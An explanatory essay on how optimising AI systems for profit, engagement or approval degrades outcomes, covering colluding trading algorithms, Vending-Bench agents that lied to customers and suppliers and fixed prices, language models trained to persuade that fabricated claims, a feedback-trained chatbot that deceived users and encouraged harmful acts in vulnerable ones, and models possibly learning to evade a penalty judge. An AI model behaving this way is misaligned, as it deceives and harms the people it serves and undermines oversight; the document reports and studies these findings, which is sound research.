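The public would like market prices to reflect what informed traders know, but those traders profit from what prices don't yet reflect. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a model of such a market with programs that learn from their own profits. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated, generalised version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

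In Kyle's model, informed traders know a share's value v, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. Informed traders limit the size of their orders because large orders would reveal what they know. How much they limit them determines price informativeness, the fraction of uncertainty about v that knowing the price removes.

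In the simplest version, there is a single round of trading, and v and the noise orders each have a variance of 1. In equilibrium, N competing informed traders together order √N·v. The noise orders are added to this, and the price removes N/(N + 1) of the uncertainty about v. If the informed traders act as one, they order v in total, and the price removes half of the uncertainty however many of them there are.

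| Informed traders | Price informativeness | Their combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, competing | 91% | 0.29 |
| Two, competing | 67% | 0.47 |
| Any number, colluding perfectly | 50% | 0.50 |

Two traders who collude increase their profit by only 6%, while price informativeness falls by 17 percentage points. A small improvement in the proxy can come with a large loss for the public. The extra profit comes from the noise traders, because the market is now less liquid and each order moves the price further.

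These figures describe textbook competition and textbook collusion. Dou and colleagues wanted to find out which of the two the learning programs would approach. Their programs try to find the order x that achieves the maximum in this equation from their slides:

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ·E[V(s′) | s, x] }.

The trading programs use *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation, counting both immediate profit and weighted future profit, and updates the estimate after every trade. The programs have no model of the market and cannot communicate, yet they sustained profits above the competitive level, and the market became less efficient.

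Dou and colleagues identify two routes to this result. The first is a *price-trigger strategy*, in which traders hold back as long as prices look normal and trade aggressively for a while if a price suggests that somebody has defected. Without this threat, collusion would be hard to sustain because defecting can be very profitable. In the single-round model, one member of a ten-trader cartel could triple its profit, from 0.05 to 0.15, by ordering more while the others held back and the market maker priced as before. The threat works only if prices reveal a defector, so there must be little noise trading. Much of the market must also consist of investors who don't react to information.

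Under other conditions, collusive profits come from a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call *over-pruning bias*. Suppose an aggressive order earns 5 or loses 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1, while a cautious order always earns 0.8. A program tries each once, then keeps using whichever has the better average so far. Half the time, the aggressive order loses on its first trial and the program never tries it again. If it wins, the program keeps using it but may still abandon it after a losing streak. The program can therefore correct an overestimate of the aggressive order's value, but not an underestimate that makes it stop using the order. When every program abandons aggressive orders this way, they all earn more, as if they had agreed to trade cautiously.

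An earlier version of the paper concludes that price informativeness and liquidity can both fall, and attributes this to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". The price-trigger route appears only when prices are fairly inefficient and traders' information advantage is limited, but the learning flaw persists even when prices are highly efficient or the information advantage is large.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and by the Wharton paper's own account the traders' behaviour involves no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strong for over-pruning, where each program has just learned badly. It also matters in law, where cases often depend on whether there was an agreement. But the choice of word doesn't change how little prices reveal about the share's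 value.

A single trader can also learn to distort prices. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Mizuta ran an artificial stock market 15 million times, using a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary and select trading plans. When the trader's orders could move the price, the best plan was to buy heavily. This drove the price up, and it kept rising after it passed the share's fundamental value. Mizuta classes this as market manipulation.

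Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that ignored the trader's orders, as in a backtest. This time the trader bought because the price was below the fundamental value, and it never discovered manipulation. Both searches used profit as the measure, but when the trader could move prices, profit rewarded manipulation rather than a correct view of value. A backtest cannot reveal a strategy that works only by moving the price, so a clean one is no evidence that a trading program will behave the same way when its orders are real.

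### How much depends on the modeller's choices

The main objection to all these simulations is that the researchers chose the environment in which the system learned. Carroll and colleagues say they set up theirs so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. If simulated readers instead became more predictable as they became better informed, the same recommender would educate them. Driving up a share price is profitable only if the other simulated traders don't sell in time. The results show that a system can learn these strategies, but not how often real users or markets reward them.

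Krueger and colleagues tested whether their results depended on population-based training by replacing it with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents again learned to cooperate in the small game, but only when T was greater than 1, which links the effect to the longer horizon.

They then tried plain Q-learning with no weight on future rewards and no outer algorithm, and in three of five runs the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent made random moves only occasionally, so it usually repeated its previous action. It therefore mostly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) with the reward for defecting after defection (−0.5). This made cooperation look better, even though defecting always earns a higher reward in the current step. Giving future rewards no weight is therefore a less reliable safeguard than it seems.

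The news simulation has many adjustable settings, but its results kept the same general pattern as long as the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than individual users' interests. An established platform may well not meet these conditions.

A company can't observe its users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a neural network could estimate them. They trained it on 7,500 histories of simulated users' choices and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. Measured by the tastes users would have had with a random feed, the unpenalised long-horizon system had a true value of −1.09, but the network's estimate was 2.05, which left out most of the damage. The network did rank both penalised long-horizon systems above both unpenalised ones, and its predictions of taste stayed fairly accurate when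 the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong assumption about how people choose. All of its data came from the same simulated world, so this doesn't test whether real tastes change as the simulation assumes.

The objection is weaker for markets because the trading study has two routes to collusion, and changing the amount of noise may replace one with the other instead of restoring competition. Dou and colleagues describe the collusion as robust for this reason. The second route depends more on the choice of algorithm. A firm whose program kept retesting aggressive orders could learn that they are profitable, and rivals that had merely learned badly would have no strategy for punishing it. The first route, price triggers, depends instead on the horizon, since it works only if ρ is large enough for a trader to care about being punished later.

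### Language models told to make money

The recommenders and traders above learned from engagement or profit, which changed their parameters or determined which versions survived. By contrast, a language model that runs a simulated shop is already trained when somebody instructs it to make money, and the final bank balance doesn't change the model.

In *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. The agent was too generous, which shows that an instruction to seek profit doesn't by itself make a model ruthless. According to Willison, customers talked it into handing out discount codes, it gave away goods including a tungsten cube, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

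Andon Labs, the evaluation company that helped run the shop, also built a simulated version called Vending-Bench. The Decoder reported that in the first edition, an agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and went through about 2,000 interactions. Early models often lost track of what they were doing. The second edition lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its average year-end balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results.

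By early 2026 the agents had become much better at business, and some had begun to cheat. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives year-end balances of $8,017 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When a customer asked for a refund for an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 agreed but did not pay. Claude World reports that the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount.

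These are failures of accuracy because the agent made false statements to people who relied on them. A discount obtained by lying raises the agent's balance, which does not measure honesty. The newer Claude Opus 5 likewise invented competitors' quotes in negotiations with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the Arena, a version in which several agents compete at the same location. TechFeed adds that, unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that warranted them.

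The agents both fixed prices with rivals and broke those agreements. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, every agent bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, in a market where customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all its runs. Breaking an agreement is bad faith towards rivals, but it benefits customers, who pay more when the agreement holds. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 joined a price agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

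The differences between models are large but are based on few runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one.

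Opus 4.6 cheated and won, while Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but this is weak evidence that cheating increases profit. Andon Labs attributes Opus 4.8's poor results largely to incompetence. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, negotiated worse prices and often left its machine mostly empty. Fable 5 lied and proposed cartels but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

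The instructions may also explain part of the behaviour. According to hugobowne's notes on tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, the Arena prompt included a warning that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down. A milder prompt might produce milder conduct. The models also often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, the agent might treat real customers the same way, or it might cheat only when it believes that nobody can be hurt. TechFeed notes that only days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic's tests had found less deception in Opus 5 than in the company's other recent models.

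Andon Labs suggests that models behave this way when their training environments reward it. The runs cannot test that, because they don't vary the training. To test the effect of training for profit, researchers would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for its balance and the other for something else, and then give both the same shop and instructions.

Even without such training, a shop owner could select for profit by choosing whichever agent ends the year with the most money. In TechRadar's comparison, the owner would have chosen Opus 4.6, which left refunds unpaid. In the Arena runs with Fable 5, an owner using the same rule would have rejected the only model that proposed cartels.

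## Experiments with language models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on an audience's choices and then checked whether their texts had become more false or harmful. They used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products based on Amazon descriptions, short election speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to make the texts appealing but stay faithful to the source.

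OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down some thoughts and chose one text. The characters did not see the source, so they could not check either text against it.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they had the model write two texts for each of 1,024 sources, then fine-tuned it on the text that most of the characters chose. *Text feedback* did the same but also trained the model to predict the characters' written thoughts. They then tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources.

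The reported gains are the percentage points by which the win rate exceeds 50%. Two equally good models would each win half the time, so a gain of 6.26 means the trained model won 56.26% of the choices. The gain does not show a rise in total sales, because both texts advertised the same product and every character had to pick one. If a rival seller trained its model equally well, the win rate would return to 50%, but any extra false claims would remain.

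### More wins and more false claims

To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each text. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. For disinformation, it was whether the text contained numbers that were not in the source. This second check misses false statements without numbers, and it flags correct figures that the writing model added from its training data. The table shows the results.

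| Task and check | Model | Gain, rejection fine-tuning | Gain, text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 6.26 | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, new numbers | Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
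| Elections, new numbers | Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, new numbers | Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, new numbers | Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 14.7% under one method and 28.9% under the other, even though Llama also won more often after training.

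Two more checks covered populist phrases, such as "take back", and encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts. The share of speeches with populist language rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. The share encouraging unsafe or illegal acts stayed below 2% throughout.

The abstract of El and Zou's paper pairs some gains and harms from different models or training methods, and the paper's listing at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the error. For sales, it pairs Llama's 6.3% gain from rejection fine-tuning with the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain from text feedback with Qwen's increases from rejection fine-tuning, which were 22.3% for disinformation and 12.5% for populism. Llama's corresponding increases were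 26.2% and 8.5%. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. In the corrected pairs, harm still rises with the win rate, but by different amounts, and the increase for sales is less than half as large.

Some of the increases are too small to mean much individually. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou ran the same check three times on the untrained model's pitches, it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them, a wider spread than the rise itself. They also validated each check on only ten positive and ten negative examples. Four of the checks matched human labels on 18 of the 20 examples, and the check for unsafe encouragement matched on 16. These results suggest that the checks work on obvious cases, but ten examples of each kind are too few to establish error rates as small as the changes in question.

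### A second audience and a test with people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each member lived in a city. The models again won more often after training, but the harm was less consistent. On average across models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 9.2% on average, but only because of one large increase for Qwen with text feedback, and it fell in the other three cases.

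The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much the rates vary by chance. The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But the share of posts with new numbers was 1.66% and 2.70% for Qwen, and 7.78% and 5.86% for Llama. Llama's apparent improvement after training is about as large as the difference between its two untrained rates. The most reliable findings are that misrepresentation and populism each rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, and that Qwen's social media disinformation rose clearly under text feedback with both audiences.

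In the only test with people, 38 participants compared pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after text-feedback training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than their p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The result is still decent evidence that the simulated audience's taste in pitches resembles people's. But the participants did not buy anything and could not find out whether a pitch was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who have other sources of information, may punish made-up claims.

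### What the training rewarded

One of the trained models wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description does not mention. Normally a pitch includes such a detail because the product has the feature. If the model adds the detail without support from the description, and the audience likes it, the pitch wins more often though the product is no better. That would be causal Goodhart, and a buyer could also call it adversarial because the seller caused it.

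The experiment doesn't show that the audience rewarded the invented numbers. If Qwen had only learned to copy the winning posts, the share with new numbers could at most have doubled, because each winner was chosen from a pair. Copying could have raised the share from 1.66% to about 3.3%, but it reached 4.79%. Starting from the 2.70% in the second experiment, posts with new numbers would have had to win almost nine in ten of their pairings to reach 4.79%. Qwen may have picked up a general habit of giving specific figures, or fine-tuning might have made it less careful with its sources regardless of what the audience preferred. Its sales results support the second explanation, since under rejection fine-tuning the share of misleading pitches rose by more than half while the win rate hardly changed.

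Two further experiments would separate these explanations. El and Zou had no control model fine-tuned without regard to the audience's choices. Training one on a randomly chosen text from each pair would show how much of the harm comes from fine-tuning itself. They could also test what the audience rewards by adding an invented detail to one of two otherwise identical pitches. If the altered pitch wins more often, the invented detail is swaying the audience; otherwise, the false claims are a side effect of training.

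### Persuasion and accuracy in conversations with people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to win them over to a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

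Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of all the claims as accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model as one way to make the models more persuasive. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. According to their preprint, the persuading model wrote 12 replies at every turn, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant received the one with the highest score. This method only ranks replies, so it doesn't change the persuading model.

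Using a reward model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points from an average of 7.3. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, which is about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. Commercial models gained much less persuasive effect, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies were more alike and there was less to choose from.

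Another method was to fine-tune the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This did not make them noticeably more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, possibly because some of the conversations came from more capable models. Choosing training examples for their persuasiveness therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. Among open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

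The largest losses of accuracy came from prompting the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation, and this one was the most effective, 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

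With the information prompt, a smaller share of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but people heard more accurate claims in total. The model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. That works out at more than 15 accurate claims instead of fewer than 8, and more than 9 inaccurate ones instead of about 2. Whether the person ends up better informed depends on how well they can tell the two apart, which the experiments did not test.

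Combining the most effective model, prompt and methods would give an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points. In such conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. The preprint gives 22.1 claims and 29.7% instead, but its figures for the reward model and the information prompt are the same.

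### Are false claims more persuasive?

These results do not establish whether false claims persuaded people or simply accompanied something else that did. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, but its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

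This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. The fabrication test is weak support, however, because the instruction added only about one inaccurate claim in forty. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, the difference would have been hard to detect. The comparison across conditions uses far more data, but it shows only a correlation.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, offers an explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: as a model makes more claims, it may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. This would be extremal Goodhart, because the first few claims make a conversation more persuasive and more informative, but beyond some point further claims add errors as well as persuasion.

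If accuracy falls because the model has to supply many facts, it should also fall when a model has to give 25 facts on a subject without trying to persuade anyone. A model that could draw on a long list of verified facts should then stay accurate and be almost as persuasive. If false claims are persuasive, restricting a model to verified facts should make it less convincing, and the effect would be a causal form of Goodhart's law. The reward model's scoring errors may also produce a regressional form, but errors unrelated to accuracy would not lower accuracy.

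### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation how training on thumbs-up ratings could go wrong. Their work came some months before OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for flattering its users. They had a small Llama model talk with simulated users, trained it on the conversations those users rated up or down, and repeated this until its ratings stopped improving.

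In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. This is causal Goodhart, because a successful booking would normally lead to a good rating, but the false statement produces the rating without the booking. One test would be to show users the tool's output before they give a rating. If the model then stops lying, its earlier lies depended on users not seeing the error.

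In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users gullible enough to approve of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. For almost every user, approval was a good proxy for appropriate advice. If a company read 100 random conversations, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a gullible user.

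The therapy result looks like extremal Goodhart, because the original model almost never encouraged harmful acts and early ratings would have given little sign that some users approved of such encouragement. Researchers could test this by checking whether gullible users rated the original model's good advice above its bad advice. If they did, and stopped only with the kinds of replies that training introduced, the effect is extremal. If they never rated good advice more highly, their ratings were a bad proxy from the start.

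Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users, so their experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such people, but not how many there are. The model also needs some sign of who they are to target them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting in its own training and compares it with training in which the user's type is hidden. In theory, a model that can't tell users apart learns to suit an average of them. Removing personal details might therefore replace serious harm to a few people with milder harm to many.

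Evidence from live products is scarce. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites Han and colleagues, who trained a reward model to predict positive reactions from real users. The product improved on its live measure, but they found pressure towards reward hacking, which they had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

### Training on judges' approval

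Paid judges are harder to exploit individually than users because the model usually knows nothing about them, but they can still be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the study, models trained this way learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right.

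They also ran the kind of comparison that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks. They trained a model with the correct answers as the reward instead of an imperfect measure, and had people evaluate its work on 160 questions. The model gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The increase in wrong answers that people accepted was also smaller than with the imperfect reward. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that the target caused most of the harm.

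Correct answers were not always convincing. On the factual questions, the training rewarded the right answer but not a good explanation, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming questions, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. A company that chose its factual model by evaluators' approval might well have rejected the more accurate version. The method also needs questions with known answers, which don't exist for most political arguments or sales pitches.

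The effect of the imperfect reward was causal if the models gained approval by making wrong answers look right, and extremal if judges could assess the original model's answers but not the unfamiliar kinds that training introduced. Researchers could distinguish the two by having the same judges evaluate correct and incorrect answers in both the old and the new style.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes from the human preferences in the training data, not from a reward model's failure to learn them. It analyses an idealised case in which unlimited data lets a reward model reproduce people's preferences exactly. If people prefer agreement, that model will reward agreement too. Collecting more of the same judgements reduces random error, and with it the regressional effect, but can't correct a preference that the judges share.

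### Fabricated evidence in mock trials

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, held between 1674 and 1913, to study fabrication more closely. A language model acting as prosecutor had three turns to persuade another model, acting as juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify fabricated claims by comparing them with the list.

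Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to persuade a juror to convict. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the 4-billion model's average rise went from 49 percentage points before training to 86 afterwards, and the 8-billion model's from 37 to 86. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

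*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on persuasive texts about harmless topics can make it more likely to argue for harmful positions that nobody asked it to defend. Harmful behaviour may therefore spread beyond the training topics even when the training material isn't false.

In the trials, false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, along with misrepresenting real evidence and pressing the juror to change their mind. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, were also positively associated with persuasion. This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims didn't make conversations more persuasive for people. But Wei and colleagues adjusted only for the case, the prompt and the model, not for the total number of claims. A prosecutor who makes more claims will probably be more persuasive and also fabricate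 more. The juror was also a language model, which may be easier than a person to convince with invented evidence.

The experiment still fits causal Goodhart better than *Moloch's Bargain* does, because a juror's belief should rise when the evidence is strong, but the prosecutor raised it without changing the evidence on record. Comparing speeches that are identical except for one fabricated claim would test this directly.

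When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their fabricated claims were accurate, the models made more mistakes after training than before, and more when acting as prosecutor. Some of the false claims may therefore have been errors rather than deliberate lies. Errors and lies suggest different remedies, and Wei and colleagues tested both kinds.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to instruct models to be truthful, but false claims mostly increased in *Moloch's Bargain* even though the models had this instruction. Wei and colleagues also gave the prosecutor definitions of every acceptable and unacceptable tactic. Before training, this reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per trial by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Fine-tuning the models first on 614 honest examples reduced it further, by up to 45%. But once the models were trained for persuasion, they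 quickly returned to unacceptable tactics. They sometimes correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning just before using them.

Extra training in recognising fabrications didn't help much either. The models became almost perfect at identifying false claims but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. Ignorance was therefore not the main cause, and the models were still rewarded for whatever persuaded the juror.

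Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of unacceptable tactic that appeared in a trial:

reward = rise in the juror's belief + formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of types used

Training with the penalty cut the number of unacceptable tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Persuasion, measured by the rise in the juror's belief, improved by only 27% and 26%, whereas training without the penalty had improved it by about 76% and 132%, starting from a simpler prompt. Combining the penalty with honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini gave the best results, reducing unacceptable tactics by 72% and 61% and improving persuasion by 31% and 49%.

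The penalty worked less well on false and misleading claims than on pressure and threats, perhaps partly because of its design. It counts each type of tactic once per trial, so the first fabricated claim adds a penalty of 0.3 and later ones add nothing. A prosecutor also gains from fabricating whenever doing so raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Penalising every false claim would be an obvious improvement.

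The models may also have learned to avoid detection. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, decided when to apply the penalty and measured how much behaviour had improved. A prosecutor whose fabrications it missed would have looked honest. Checks by people, or by a model that played no part in the training, would show how much of the improvement is real.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. They also mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. Harmful behaviour in the therapy task barely declined, but scores on standard safety tests improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy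 had worked.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that a penalty for agreement is fairly easy to apply if a reliable detector exists. It is harder to tell whether the penalty also removes useful agreement, such as agreement with a user who is right.

Even if a penalty works, a seller who uses it loses some persuasive power relative to rivals who don't, so a company that cares only about sales has little reason to adopt it alone. Model providers can impose limits on all their customers at once. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the same kind of training for sales and social media. Such limits also can't stop anyone from training an open model, as El and Zou did for their election experiment.

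## Audits and field experiments on social media feeds

Most of the language-model experiments relied on simulated users or on people who knew they were in a test. Studies of social media feeds involve real readers, real posts and rankings that companies have tuned for years. Researchers outside the companies mainly use two designs. In an *audit*, they record which posts the algorithm shows and compare them with another selection, such as the newest posts. In a *field experiment*, they give randomly chosen people a different feed and compare what the groups think, feel or know. Few of these studies checked whether posts were true, so the evidence is much better on anger and division than on accuracy.

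### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023. The 806 users in the United States who took part installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it recorded the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The user then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. Some users took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of ratings.

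Users rated emotions from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and how their feelings about the other side of politics changed from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one they were rating, and the researchers scored their answers as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no.

| Average rating | Newest tweets | Algorithm's tweets | Effect in standard deviations |
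|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wants similar tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
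| Wants similar tweets, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The last column makes the differences look larger than they would feel to a user, because the researchers divided each effect by the spread between users' *average* ratings, which is smaller than the spread between single tweets. For example, about three more tweets in a hundred attacked political opponents. The pattern is still reliable, since it held after correcting for the 26 outcomes tested, and GPT-4 gave broadly similar results when it labelled the tweets in place of the readers.

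Readers of the algorithm's ranking felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make them happier and less angry, because companies test whether a ranking brings people back.

The chronological feed used as a baseline already reflects some of the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts that the algorithm once showed them and learn to write what it promotes. The audit may therefore understate the algorithm's long-run effect. It could also overstate the effect of ranking itself, because X's algorithmic feed in 2023 included posts from accounts that users did not follow, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) confirmed from their own data in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Part of the extra anger may come from adding those posts rather than from ranking.

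Headline tests avoid that problem because the story stays the same. Upworthy, an American website, routinely showed random groups of visitors different headlines for one story to see which got the most clicks. Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headline versions in the 2023 paper *Negativity drives online news consumption*. The versions had received 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word went with a 2.3% higher click rate, while positive words went with a lower one. Since about 1.5% of views led to a click, one more negative word corresponded to three or four extra clicks per 10,000 views.

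That is a small gain for one headline, but a publisher that always keeps the winner applies the same pressure to every story. If the publisher treats clicks as a sign of a good story, this is also a clear case of causal Goodhart, because the headline raises clicks without changing the story. The tests don't show that the negative headlines were less accurate, and for a story about a failed rescue, the negative headline may well be the accurate one. Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, but its writers chose the words, so headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways too.

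Some kinds of engagement probably select for anger more than others. X's algorithm gives particular weight to the chance that a user will reply, according to Stanford University (2026), and people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts that interest them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces the feed's misalignment to tensions between values within engagement itself.

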